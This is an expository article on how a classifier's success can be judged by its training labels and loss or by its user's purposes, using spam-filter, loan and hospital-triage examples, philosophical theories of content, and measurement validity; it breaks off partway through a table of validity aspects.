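# Internal and external criteria of success and failure for a classifier

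## What it means for a classifier to succeed or fail

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts e-mail into spam and not spam, a screening program sorts X-rays by whether they show signs of disease, and a bank's software sorts loan applications into those to grant and those to refuse. In machine learning, a training procedure works out the sorting rule from examples instead of a person writing it. The classifier can therefore be judged by the standard used in training or by the standard of the person who uses its outputs. It can do well by one and badly by the other, in which case whether it made an error depends on which standard is meant.

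### From labelled examples to a test score

Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, describes classification as building a rule that assigns objects to one of a prespecified set of classes, using only measurements taken on those objects. The rule is built from objects whose classes are already known. Each object's recorded class is its label, and statisticians call the method "supervised" because it is as if a supervisor had supplied the labels. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the example of a spam filter. People label e-mails as spam or not spam, training finds patterns in the features of those e-mails, and the filter applies the patterns to unlabeled e-mails.

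Training needs some way to tell a better rule from a worse one. The loss does this job: it is a function that takes an output and a label and returns a number, larger for a worse match. With two classes there are only four combinations of output and label, so choosing a loss comes down, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains, to putting a cost on each of the four. The simplest choice charges 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. Write xᵢ for the i-th example, yᵢ for its label, f for a candidate rule and ℓ for the loss. The average loss over n examples is then

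(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

and training searches a family of possible rules for one that makes this average small. The designer would rather make small the expected loss over every case that could turn up, but has only the sample to go on. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) links the two quantities by assuming that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Hand suspects that in practice the training data fail to represent future cases more often than they succeed.

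Many classifiers compute a score and then compare it with a threshold to assign a class. For example, a spam filter with a threshold of 0.8 sends a message that scores 0.83 to the junk folder, but with a threshold of 0.9 it delivers the same message to the inbox. Raising the threshold lets more spam through and sends fewer genuine messages to junk, without changing any scores. Two offices that use the same trained model with different thresholds therefore have, in effect, different classifiers.

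A classifier can fit its training examples and do badly on others, so developers hold back some labelled data as a test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. Developers can do anything they like with the training set, and models are ranked by their results on the test set. Test accuracy is the share of test examples on which the classifier's output matches the label. Because the test examples usually get their labels in the same way as the training examples, a classifier can reproduce a fault in the labelling without losing accuracy.

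### Three things that "the model's objective" can mean

For a single input x, say a loan application, the target g(x) is the property the user wants detected, such as whether the bank will lose money on the loan. The label y is what the records show, and f(x) is the trained model's output.

In consumer lending, g(x) and y readily differ. Hand reports that lenders commonly count a customer as having defaulted once repayments are three months late, and he points out that people chose this cut-off and might prefer four months if economic conditions changed. A borrower who fell three months behind and then paid everything back with interest is labelled "default", even though the bank profited. Such a label is called a proxy label because it records something other than the target, which nobody measured.

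People run together at least three things when they speak of a model's objective, and the notation helps to keep them apart.

- The external criterion is the standard of success that a user, a designer or another observer applies to the model's outputs. It asks whether f(x) agrees with g(x) on the cases the user will meet, with whatever weight the user gives to each kind of mistake.
- The internal criterion is the standard that training optimised the model to meet. The labels, the loss and the training data set it between them. It asks how well f(x) agrees with y on the training examples, as the loss measures agreement.
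- The learned rule is the rule that the trained model in fact follows. It is f itself, over every input the model could receive, including kinds of input that the training data never contained.

European regulation draws part of this distinction. The European Commission treats a system's objectives as internal to the system, while its intended purpose is "externally oriented" and includes the setting in which people will use it. The two may differ. But the Commission's "objectives" include both goals that a developer encodes, such as a cost function, and goals that an observer infers from the system's behaviour. The term therefore covers both the internal criterion and the learned rule, which can differ from each other as much as either differs from what the user wants.

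In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) give a reason for keeping internal and external criteria separate. They imagine a program trained to light a lamp when a photograph shows a stop sign, using one pile of photographs with stop signs and one pile without. Success in training shows only that the program responds to some property that most of the first pile has and most of the second lacks, and many properties fit that description. Two networks trained on the same photographs, with some randomness in the training, can sort new photographs slightly differently. Their learned rules must then differ, although the internal criterion was the same for both. A few strips of coloured tape on a stop sign may keep the lamp from lighting. Cappelen and Dever observe that this is a "misclassification" only if the program really was a stop sign detector, and not a detector of some other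 property. A driver relying on the lamp does not need to settle that question, because the output is wrong by the driver's external criterion either way.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) makes a similar three-way distinction between the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the objective the designer writes down) and the revealed specification (what the system does in use). The names come from DeepMind, whose researchers, according to Analytics India Magazine, also called them the wishes, the blueprint and the behaviour. These terms closely match the ones above, except that a revealed specification is observed behaviour, whereas a learned rule also covers inputs that nobody has tried yet, which are often the ones an auditor worries about.

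The internal criterion need not resemble the user's standard. *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that designers often choose a loss because the rule that minimises it has some desired property. Such a loss need not correspond to any harm a user suffers. Hand criticises the same mismatch in practice, in cases where a modeller fits a model by making the recorded labels as probable as possible, judges it by its error rate, and gives it to someone for whom some errors are worse than others. Of these three criteria, only the last, how bad the errors are for the user, matters to the person using the model.

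### Four ways for an output to be right or wrong

An output can match both the label and the target, only the label, only the target, or neither. Suppose an office trains a spam filter on messages its staff have marked, and the staff want to keep out fraud and unsolicited advertising. In each of the four cases below, the filter sends the message to the junk folder.

| | f(x) = g(x): right by the target | f(x) ≠ g(x): wrong by the target |
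|---|---|---|
| **f(x) = y: right by the label** | Right by both. The message is a fake lottery win, and staff marked it as spam. | Right by the label only. The message is a newsletter that an employee had asked for, forgot about and marked as spam. |
| **f(x) ≠ y: wrong by the label** | Right by the target only. The message is a forged bank letter, good enough to fool the person who marked it as genuine. | Wrong by both. The message is a real invoice, and staff marked it as genuine. |

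Test accuracy counts every case in the upper row as a success and every case in the lower row as a failure. Catching the forged bank letter therefore lowers the filter's score, even though the office wanted it caught, and losing the newsletter raises the score.

A classifier can agree with its labels and still be wrong about the target those labels stand in for. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give a similar example from school, where a student who copies another's homework gets the right answers and good marks without learning what the homework was meant to teach. Rudner and Toner describe a more serious case, Amazon's recruiting tool. The target was a strong candidate, but Amazon trained the tool on the résumés of people it had hired, so the label recorded past hiring. The tool gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". If earlier recruiters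 had passed over a strong woman, a low rating matched the record but was wrong about her. It is unclear how far Amazon used the tool in practice.

When there are only two classes, an output can be right by one standard and wrong by the other only where label and target disagree. Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose the labels contradict the target in 10% of cases. A model with perfect test accuracy then reproduces every one of those bad labels and is right about the target 90% of the time. A model with 95% test accuracy could be right about the target anywhere from 85% to 95% of the time. It reaches the top of that range if all its departures from the labels fall on bad labels, and the bottom if none do. So the model with the lower test score may be the better one for the user, and the score alone cannot show whether it is. (With three or more classes there is one further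 possibility, in which output, label and target all differ.)

Engineers judge failure by what somebody requires of a system. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows an international standard that defines failure as the loss of a system's ability to perform a required function, or its inability to perform within specified limits. Requirements express what the people with a stake in the system need, so a fraud filter that reproduces its labels perfectly but lets fraud through has failed. Khlaaf also warns that a system can do exactly what its owner intends and still harm other people, and that safety engineering is concerned with that harm too. Even a classifier in the "right by both" cell may therefore be meeting a bad external criterion.

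### The loan program that made more errors and lost less money

In the cases so far, the target stayed fixed while the label departed from it. The target can also change, as it does in an example from Cappelen and Dever. A programmer trains a system on thousands of a bank's past loans, checking each verdict against whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. The system becomes good at this but still errs in both directions. The programmer then realizes that some errors cost the bank more than others. A missed default loses money the bank has lent, while refusing a good borrower loses only the interest, and mistakes on large loans cost more than mistakes on small ones. So the programmer changes the feedback, giving each verdict a damage score equal to the money it cost the bank, and retrains the system to keep the damage small. The retrained system may well misjudge more loans than the old one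 did, but the bank's profits rise.

The story has no figures, so those below are invented, and they simplify it by assigning the same cost to every missed default. Rule A was trained on defaults and rule B on damage, and both classify the same applications.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults missed | 40 | 15 |
| Good loans refused | 40 | 105 |
| Total errors | 80 | 120 |
| Cost of missed defaults, at 50,000 each | 2,000,000 | 750,000 |
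| Cost of refused good loans, at 5,000 each | 200,000 | 525,000 |
| Total cost | 2,200,000 | 1,275,000 |

By moving from A to B the bank catches 25 more defaults, which saves 1.25 million, and turns away 65 more people who would have repaid, which costs 325,000. It is 925,000 better off with half as many errors again. (A real bank could not fill in the row of refused good loans so easily. As Hand notes, a lender never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have behaved.)

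Whether B is the worse rule depends on what its "yes" means. If "yes" means "this borrower will repay" and "no" means "this borrower will default", then B is worse, because it gives 120 false verdicts where A gives 80, and the money saved does not make any of them true. Cappelen and Dever suggest another reading, on which retraining has turned a detector of defaults into a detector of costly defaults. "Yes" would now mean "safe from costly default", and the system would not be making more mistakes.

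That suggestion doesn't yet fit the table. It means that a "yes" to a tiny loan that later goes bad is no longer false, but it doesn't help with the 105 refusals. Those borrowers would have repaid, so a "no" that predicts a costly default is still false. B comes out ahead only if its verdicts are about whether the loan is a good bet rather than how it turns out, so that "yes" means "at these prices, this loan is worth making". For example, lending to an applicant with a one-in-five chance of default carries an expected loss of 10,000 against an expected gain of 4,000. "No" is the right answer, even if this applicant is one of the four in five who would have repaid. On this reading, refusing a borrower who would have repaid doesn't prove an error, and the figure of 120 no longer measures anything the bank asked about. Total cost is the better guide, and B's total cost is lower.

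Each application gets the same verdict under these readings, and only the external criterion changes. Parties other than the bank have their own criteria. B refuses 65 additional people who would have repaid, and they may reasonably call it the worse rule, as may a regulator who cares about access to credit. Whichever standard applies, someone has to set it before counting the errors. If a bank could redescribe the task after seeing the results, it could call any classifier successful. This is one reason philosophers have looked for something firmer than the owner's word to settle what a model's task is.

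Cappelen and Dever extend the example. The programmer, unsure which features of a loan matter, now uses the bank's overall financial health as the feedback. Profits rise sharply, and the chief executive asks what the program looks for in an application. The programmer cannot say. They argue that "loans that improve the bank's finances" is no answer. If a human adviser gave that reply when asked for his method, his employers would think he was holding something back. He must be looking for some feature of the applications, and the bank's health is only his reason for looking for it. The programmer is in the same position as those employers, knowing the internal criterion because it is written in the code, but not yet knowing the rule the program has learned.

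### The order of work

For a designer or an auditor, the questions have a natural order, since most of them depend on the answer to an earlier one. The first is whether a model can have a task of its own, because if training alone determined what the outputs mean, a user's complaint about them would be irrelevant. Next, the user has to state the target and how bad each kind of mistake is, and someone has to check that the input contains enough information to identify that target. Once g(x) is written down, an auditor can find where the labels and the loss depart from it, then test which f training produced.

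At that stage, an evaluator can sort the apparent errors, which are outputs that an observer calls wrong before anyone has settled which standard applies. This sorting is harder for language models because developers train them largely to predict text, while users judge them by other standards. The last step is to decide whether success in training gives this user good reason to rely on the system and, if it does not, what to change.

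## What makes a task the model's own

Suppose the staff who marked e-mails to train an office's spam filter marked every newsletter as spam, including ones colleagues had asked for. The trained filter now sends all newsletters to the junk folder. An employee whose newsletter ends up there complains that the filter has made a mistake. A colleague replies that it did exactly what it learned from the examples, and that she wanted a different filter. They agree that the newsletter is in the wrong place by her standard, but disagree about whether the filter has a standard of its own and, if so, whether the output meets it.

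Philosophers have long had the same disagreement about minds. A perception is about something, which they call its content, and it can be mistaken. Someone who glimpses a cow through a window at night, for example, may take it for a horse. Philosophers disagree about what makes that brain state a false perception of a horse rather than a true perception of something else. Some answers appeal to people's intentions, others to what the state responds to, where it came from or what it leads to. All of these answers can be applied to classifiers, though not equally well.

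### The designer's intentions

The simplest answer is that a classifier is a tool, and its task is whatever its designers and users intend. Cappelen and Dever give this view to an imaginary engineer called Alfred. Alfred says that when a medical program prints that a mole is probably malignant, the programmer is the one speaking, just as the programmer greets the world when code prints "Hello World". The view needs no theory of meaning for machines, and it explains why we don't look to a hammer itself to find out its purpose.

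Against this view, they imagine a perverse programmer who leaves the trained network alone but changes the message, so that photographs of malignant moles now produce an announcement that the patient is guilty of murder. If the programmer's intentions alone fixed the task, the medical program would have become a terrible piece of legal software. Alfred protests that its whole training history made it a medical detector, but he is then no longer appealing to intentions. Another version has no words that could mislead anyone. The programmer of their stop sign program privately decides that its blinking lamp will mean that there is a giraffe.

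These cases are objections to letting a maker's private whims define the task, but they are much weaker objections to using a purpose that the maker has published and other people rely on. A manufacturer cannot turn a thermometer into a barometer by changing its mind, because customers bought the device and read it as a thermometer. Even with a published purpose, whether an output is an error still depends on people. If one office wants newsletters removed and another wants to keep them, the same output from the same filter is right in one office and wrong in the other. The criterion is therefore still external. It is all an auditor needs to call the output a failure, but it does not show that the filter fails by a standard of its own.

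### Horses, and cows at night

One could look for a standard in the filter itself by examining what its output responds to. On this view, a state is about whatever reliably triggers it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) survey how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation". They find that a sense of this kind, in which an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, is fairly common in machine learning.

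The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed in the 1980s why this view makes error impossible. If horses and cows at night both set off a brain state, and the state is about whatever reliably sets it off, then its content is "horse or cow at night" rather than "horse". The state is therefore correct when the animal outside the window is a cow at night. The same reasoning applies to any recurring mistake, since one can always add the misclassified cases to the content with another "or". This is known as the disjunction problem, because logicians call a statement built with "or" a disjunction. In the notation used earlier, the view defines g as whatever f picks out, so f(x) = g(x) for every x and every classifier is infallible. The office's filter, for example, would make no mistakes, because its task would be to detect spam or newsletters.

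Counting only responses under good conditions, such as daylight, presupposes the function it is meant to identify. Daylight is a good condition only if the state's function is to detect horses. If its function is to detect horses and nocturnal cows, night would do just as well.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) point out that even a correct response is ambiguous about what it represents. A dog causes brain activity by way of reflected light and an image on the retina, and the activity correlates with all three. They raise this problem, which comes from Fodor, against *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Huh and colleagues (2024) measured how far different models represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. Larger and better models agreed more, and Huh and colleagues proposed that they are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren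 object that such agreement cannot determine what any internal state is about. For example, two spam filters could agree perfectly while both grouping newsletters with fraud. Some of the agreement may also be accidental. A follow-up by Gröger and colleagues (2026), which Landau and Keren discuss, found that larger models offer more chances for spurious correlation, and that many of the reported effects disappeared after correcting for this.

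Baker and colleagues restore the possibility of error by specifying a task. Suppose a brain region responds in the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. If we consider only the information it carries, it accurately detects faces or outlets. If its task is to identify other people, its response to an outlet is a misrepresentation. But they note that a lot depends on how the task is described. The texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant if a rat's task is to get through the maze, but it matters if the task is to find food and the rat could climb out. Whoever describes the task therefore decides which responses count as errors, unless something about the system's own past settles what its task is.

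### What selection or training was for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Natural selection kept earlier hearts because they pumped blood, so pumping is the heart's function and thumping is not. A heart that stops still has this function but fails to perform it. A history of selection therefore sets a standard that present behaviour can fail to meet. Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske, Karen Neander and others have explained content in the same way, in a family of theories called teleosemantics.

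*Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* (Mendelovici, 2016) summarises Millikan's version, in which what a representation is about depends on its consumer, meaning whatever uses the representation. For example, a beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers take cover. Taking cover helped earlier beavers survive when there was danger at the time and place of the splash, so the splash represents danger at that time and place, and is false if there is none.

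An alarm can even be false most of the time. Artiga's *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics* gives the example of the cockroach, which has fine hairs on its rear end that respond to fast-moving air and trigger an escape. Most of these alarms are probably false, but they are still about predators, because the occasional true alarm explains why selection kept the mechanism. Similarly, a fraud filter may stop many honest payments for every dishonest one if its training penalised a missed fraud far more heavily than a false alarm. That alone is no reason to conclude that it detects something other than fraud.

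The standard test case is a frog that snaps at small dark things moving past it. In a pond these are often flies, but in a laboratory the frog will snap just as readily at a pellet. If its visual state means "food", the frog makes a mistake when the pellet is inedible, which is the verdict the disjunction problem seemed to rule out. But selection does not clearly single out "food" as the meaning. Millikan favours "food" because only food benefited the frog's ancestors. Neander holds that the state is about something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system evolved to respond to such things. On her reading, the frog sees the pellet correctly even though it gets no food.

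Dretske's account is closer to machine learning because it relies on learning within a lifetime. Rewards put an internal state in control of some behaviour because the state indicates a condition in the world, and indicating that condition becomes its function. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) sets out a dilemma for this account. If "indicates" means that the condition (F) held every time the state was active (N) during learning, so that P(F | N) = 1, the state's content is definite, but hardly any real learner qualifies, because animals make mistakes throughout their training and networks do so at least early on. If a probability below 1 is enough, too many conditions qualify. When a bird learns to catch flies, the same state indicates to some degree a housefly, a fly, prey, and a small dark moving speck, and each of these is correlated with the reward.

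Training a classifier selects for changes that lower the loss. The newsletter filter learned to respond to some cue, perhaps an unsubscribe link, which corresponds to the frog's dark speck. It achieved a low loss by agreeing with the staff's marks, so the label corresponds to food. The target, unsolicited mail, has no counterpart in the frog's history. It affected training only through the marks, and the staff ignored whether newsletters were unsolicited when marking them. If the reward determines the task, the filter is right to junk the newsletter.

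There are two reasons not to stop there. First, the loss is not the only thing that selects a classifier. Landau and Keren draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who allows functions to come from learning and design as well as from evolution. The staff marked e-mails because they wanted to be rid of unsolicited mail, and someone presumably installed the filter and keeps it running for that reason. Judged by this function, the output is wrong. Second, as Cappelen and Dever's loan program, which learned from the bank's overall finances, shows, a goal may explain why a program looks for some property without being that property. Agreement with the labels explains why the filter came to respond as it does, but it doesn't follow that its output means "the staff would mark this as spam". The function-based accounts therefore give the filter more than one standard that it can fail, and on the newsletter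 these standards conflict.

A classifier's function also can't be determined from its weights alone. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact double of a living person. The double behaves like the original, but on a strictly historical theory its brain states are about nothing. The same would be true of a network whose weights matched the spam filter's by chance. According to Landau and Keren, Shea's answer is that the double acquires contents once it starts to learn from success and failure. If the chance network's weights were frozen, it would never acquire contents this way, unless its users' decisions to keep or discard it also count. An auditor therefore needs a model's records as well as the model itself to determine its function.

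### Labels in place of a christening

Cappelen and Dever also look outside the network. They compare searching for meaning among its weights to studying a banknote's threads to learn why it has value. Their view is a kind of externalism, on which facts outside a thinker or a machine help determine what its states are about. They adapt Saul Kripke's account of names, on which a name attaches to a person at a christening, or something like it, and then passes from speaker to speaker. Someone who has only overheard the name "Feynman" can therefore refer to Feynman without being able to describe him correctly.

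They propose that labelling takes the place of the christening for a trained program. The output of SmartCredit, an imaginary credit-scoring system, means "high risk" because people labelled its training cases as high or low risk and the scoring function rewarded outputs that matched those labels. The system can therefore misjudge one applicant or many while its output is still about risk.

They admit that the details are less settled. Suppose a programmer called Pat mistakenly marks three people, A, B and C, as high risk. If the output means whatever the marked cases in fact have in common, it means "high risk, or one of A, B and C", and the disjunction problem returns. If it means the property Pat intended to mark, it means "high risk", and the three labels are errors. Pat may also invent cases to fill out the data. There is no fact about whether an invented person was a bad risk, so perhaps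 these cases have in common only that Pat would consider them bad risks.

The choice of loss could also matter. For an applicant who is high risk, Cappelen and Dever compare an output that gives this a probability of 0.01 with one that gives it 0.001. The Brier score, a common loss that adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the facts, rises from 1.960 to 1.996, or by less than 2%. Log loss, another common one, is the negative logarithm (here to base 10) of the probability given to the truth, and it rises from 2 to 3, or by half. Training with log loss therefore punishes confident mistakes much more. Suppose the program makes its most confident mistakes about people who speculate in bitcoin. A theory that assigns to the output the simplest property with a reliably low loss might then assign "high risk" under the Brier score, but "bitcoin speculator, or anyone else who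 is high risk" under log loss.

They suggest choosing whichever of these theories lets the people who interpret the program gain the most knowledge from it, so the choice depends on those people. If a bank never lends to speculators anyway, plain "high risk" is the more useful reading, because it gives the bank a good reason to refuse someone else. If the bank does lend to speculators, there is some reason to prefer the other reading. Two banks could run identical copies of the program, with identical training, and its output could mean different things in each, which makes it hard to see the standard as the program's own. The standard again depends on the user's purposes, though now through facts about how people use the output rather than anyone's private decision.

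An engineer might prefer to do without meanings. Dark clouds are evidence of rain without meaning anything, and a blink from the stop sign program could be evidence of a stop sign in the same way. Cappelen and Dever reply that this takes for granted what makes the program a stop sign detector. Their example of the two piles of photographs shows that training establishes only that the program responds to some property, which they call S, that went with stop signs in those photographs. They argue that this match gives no reason to expect a match in new photographs, because the known causal link runs from S to the blink and nothing comparable connects the blink to stop signs.

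This seems too strict. A good score on held-back photographs is a reason to expect similar results on more photographs from the same source, whatever S may be, but a poor reason to trust the program on other kinds of photographs, such as images altered to fool it. Cappelen and Dever do not claim to have refuted the evidence view, but they suspect that a full theory of reliability would come very close to a theory of content. For now, anyone who treats the output as evidence still has to say what it is evidence of, and in which settings.

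### What the output leads people to expect

History matters less if we test an output by what someone goes on to predict from it. Taking the animal outside for a horse is then a mistake if it leads the observer to expect the wrong things, such as seeing a horse's head by torchlight. An observer who expected a horse or a cow, at even odds, has made no mistake when the torch shows a cow, and "horse or cow at night" was a fair description of the state all along. This deals with the disjunction problem using predictions that can be checked, without relying on evolutionary history.

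In the office, staff who expect the junk folder to contain only junk never open it, so they miss their newsletters, and for them the output was wrong. Staff who know that newsletters end up there and check once a week are not misled. However, an animal uses its own perceptions, while a classifier's output usually goes to someone else. A false expectation may be the reader's own fault, as when a patient takes a 10% risk of disease to mean that they are healthy. Readers' expectations also differ, so they don't provide a standard that belongs to the filter.

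Buckner locates the standard inside the system, in how it corrects itself. On his account, a state is about whatever the system reliably gets better at tracking as it learns from failed predictions. A child who bites into a wax apple and is more careful next time already had a concept of apples, rather than of things that merely look like apples. Buckner intends this account for whole animals that learn flexibly. A classifier with frozen weights never responds to a failed prediction, so it seems to have no content of this kind. If the office retrains the filter every month on the messages that employees rescue from the junk folder, the filter and staff together do correct themselves, and the filter gets closer to catching only unsolicited mail, but the employees are still the ones who detect the errors.

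Robert Cummins, in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), drew a distinction that helps with the quarrel in the office. A representation's target is what it is supposed to represent on a given occasion, and its content is what it does represent. An error is a mismatch between the two. If a visitor to Paris uses a map of Lyon, the map may be accurate, but its content doesn't match its target. Likewise, the filter's output might have the content "bulk mail", which is true of the newsletter, while its target, given the filter's role in the office's mail system, is unsolicited mail. The colleague would then be right that the output is not false, even though the employee would also be right that there has been an error.

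Cummins's target depends on the job a representation has in the system that uses it. It coincides with g(x), the property the user wants detected, only where that job matches what the user wants. His distinction between target and content also suits maps better than yes-or-no outputs. A map of Lyon has a structure that fits Lyon and not Paris, but a "yes" or "no" would fit any division of e-mails into two groups. We need one of the other accounts to say that the content of a "yes" is "bulk mail".

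### Steady error or a different task

The filter junks every newsletter, which is harder to interpret than an occasional error. It could be making the same error each time, or it could be doing a different task well. Mendelovici argues that a theory of content should allow for consistent error, which she calls reliable misrepresentation. This requires that a state represent some property, that the organism be wrong whenever it uses the state to ascribe that property to something, and that these ascriptions regularly occur in some type of circumstance. Her main example supposes that nothing is really coloured. Seeing a tomato as red would then always be a misrepresentation, even though ripe tomatoes reliably produce the experience and the experience is useful.

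Teleosemantics has difficulty with such cases when they are stable. If seeing red goes with some property of surfaces, and that property explains why selection kept the experience, then the theory implies that the experience represents that property and is therefore accurate. Artiga, replying to an earlier paper of hers, accepts this but points out that the theory still permits a lot of steady error. A toad raised in a laboratory where every small dark moving thing is a nutritious pellet mistakes pellets for flies all its life. The content changes only after selection has acted on generations of pellet-eating toads. The theory does exclude a state that represents one property when selection kept it because of another. Artiga does not see this as an objection, since it only restates the theory.

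Mendelovici answers that a consequence can be unacceptable however directly it follows. Her best example is heaviness. People's sense of heaviness lets them sort and recognise objects, but it also leads them to expect that an object that is hard to lift on Earth will be hard to lift on the Moon. An appealing explanation is that they perceive heaviness as a property of the object alone, when they are tracking a relation between the object and others, such as the Earth. A theory of content should not rule out that explanation in advance.

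Mendelovici also complains that the theory makes it too easy to prove that colours exist, since showing that experiences of colour are useful would be enough. Artiga replies that if a property explains the survival of a mechanism, the property must have existed, and that scientists reason this way. For example, critics of the idea that mammals evolved a fear of spiders object that only 0.1% of some 35,000 kinds of spider are poisonous. Mendelovici thinks this reply assumes the theory in dispute. She compares the theory to one on which whatever she imagines is true. Its defender could restate "if I imagine it, it is true" as "if it is true, it is true", but this would not help anyone predict the future.

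The function-based account has the awkward result that retraining a classifier can make its wrong outputs count as correct without changing them. Suppose the filter came from an office where nobody asks for newsletters, and a second office installs it where many people do. Like the toad with its pellets, it is now consistently wrong about the newsletters people asked for. If the second office retrains it on careless labels that mark every newsletter as spam, its outputs may stay the same, but they are now correct by the standard of its training. An auditor who relied on training history alone would therefore miss any fault that was in the labels from the start.

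The heaviness case suggests a better check, which is to look for a conclusion that holds on one reading of the output and fails on the other. If "junk" means unsolicited mail, nobody at the office should have subscribed to the mail in the folder, whereas many people may have if it means bulk mail. The subscription records would show whether anyone had. The parallel is limited, however, because people draw conclusions from their own sense of heaviness, and those conclusions are evidence of what it represents. A simple classifier draws no conclusions from its output, so the case for calling its steady pattern an error depends on what people take the output to mean, which is an external criterion.

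### What each account tells an auditor to examine

The accounts direct an auditor to different evidence, and the newsletter gets a different verdict from each.

| What fixes the task | What the auditor examines | Is it an error to junk the newsletter? |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions of designers and users | Documents: statements of purpose, contracts, instructions to labellers | Yes, if the stated purpose was to remove unsolicited mail |
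| Whatever sets off the output | Behaviour: outputs on many kinds of message, including rare ones | No, and no recurring output ever is |
| What training and selection rewarded | Training history: labels, loss, data, retraining, reasons for choosing this model | No by the labels, yes by the reason for collecting them |
| What the output leads people to expect | Use: what staff believe and do when a message lands in junk | Yes for staff who assume that they asked for nothing in the folder |

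Behaviour shows which rule the model learned but cannot show that the rule is wrong. To show that, the auditor needs one of the other kinds of evidence, all of which depend partly on people's purposes or expectations, if only through the choice of labels. The closest thing the filter has to a standard of its own is what its training rewarded. If the filter meets that standard, the employee can still complain about how the office marked its e-mails, but not about how well the filter learned from them.

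## Stating what the user expects and checking that the input can support it

The employee who lost her newsletter had no document to point to, because the office had never written down what it wanted the filter to catch. A hospital that makes the same omission risks far more. Suppose an emergency department plans to use a classifier at its front desk to flag arriving patients for immediate attention, and its managers have agreed only that it should "find the urgent patients". That phrase is too vague to determine whether a particular flag was right. The managers need to state their external criterion more fully, then check whether any classifier could meet it with the information available at the desk.

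### Writing the criterion down before any test

The statement, like the bank's standard for its loans, should be written before anyone sees test results. It needs six entries, shown here for the invented hospital.

| Entry | What the managers first said | What they wrote down |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | "Help with triage" | Whether the nurse calls a doctor at once or sends the patient to the waiting room |
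| Target | "Urgent patients" | Patients who would die or suffer lasting harm if no doctor saw them within an hour |
| Population | "Everyone who comes in" | Adults who arrive on foot, but not by ambulance |
| Moment of prediction | "On arrival" | After the nurse has taken pulse and temperature, before any blood test |
| Cost of errors | "Missing someone is worse" | One missed urgent patient is as bad as 50 unnecessary calls |
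| Who may revise it | Nothing | The head of the department, after consulting nurses and patients, with every change dated and the tests repeated |

The entry for costs determines how probable an emergency must be before the tool should flag a patient. For example, an unnecessary call to a doctor might count as a loss of 1 and a missed urgent patient as a loss of 50. If p is the probability that the patient is urgent, the average loss is 50p without a call and 1 − p with one. Calling is better when 50p > 1 − p, that is, when p is above 1/51, or about 2%.

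Other decisions need very different thresholds. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine*, discuss guidelines for clinical trials of AI under which developers should state what action follows from an output. In their example, a tool estimates the likelihood of skin cancer, and surgeons remove the lesion if that likelihood exceeds, say, 80%. By the same arithmetic, an 80% threshold suits a case where a needless operation is four times as bad as a missed cancer, so a clinic would want a milder step, such as a biopsy, for patients below it.

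Designers shouldn't guess how much each kind of error matters to users. *How Accurate Does It Feel* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) describes a test by Kocielnik and colleagues of software that found meeting requests in e-mails. Users judged the version that avoided misses to be more accurate, although some researchers had argued that users mind false alarms more than misses.

Measuring an input over the wrong period can do as much damage as setting the wrong threshold. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a case that Human Rights Watch reported from the British benefits system. The system calculated a claimant's monthly income over a rolling month that began when the person applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and receive too little in benefits. The error arose because the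 period didn't match the way employers pay people, even though no payslip had been misread.

### From "urgent" to something a person can measure

Nobody can observe urgency directly, especially as the hospital defines it, because once a doctor has seen a patient, nobody can see what an hour's delay would have done. Social scientists call such an abstraction a construct and infer it from things they can observe. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting measure captures the concept it is said to measure.

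Reliability, a separate matter, means that a measure gives similar results when someone repeats it and nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a statistical model, based on pupils' test scores, that gave a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. But stable results can still be wrong. Averaging many measurements of someone's height with a fair ruler cancels out the errors, whereas averaging the heights that people report on dating sites leaves an error, because both sexes exaggerate, men more often and by more. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), which applies the framework to language models used as judges, treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as one of validity.

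Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) divide measurement into four levels in *Position*, and the hospital can work through them in order. It starts with a background concept, which is everything people might mean by "urgent". It narrows this to a systematized concept, an explicit definition that links urgency to observable signs, such as a collapse in blood pressure. Next it builds an instrument, perhaps a panel of doctors with written instructions for reviewing patients' records. The panel's verdicts are the fourth level, the measurements.

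Separating the levels lets people question the part they know about. Patients and nurses can object that the definition leaves out severe pain without knowing anything about software. Whether the panel applies the definition correctly is a separate question. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. For example, in two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models, the paid annotators had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group could be a stereotype.

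Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity, and Wallach and colleagues use the same seven to question both definitions and instruments.

| Aspect | What the hospital would ask about its measure of urgency |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the verdicts look plausible to an experienced nurse? |
| Content validity | Does the definition cover what matters about urgency and nothing else? |
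| Convergent validity | Do the verdicts agree with another measure of urgency that has already passed such checks? |
| Discriminant validity | Do they follow something else too closely, such as a patient's age? |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict related facts outside the definition, such as length of stay? |
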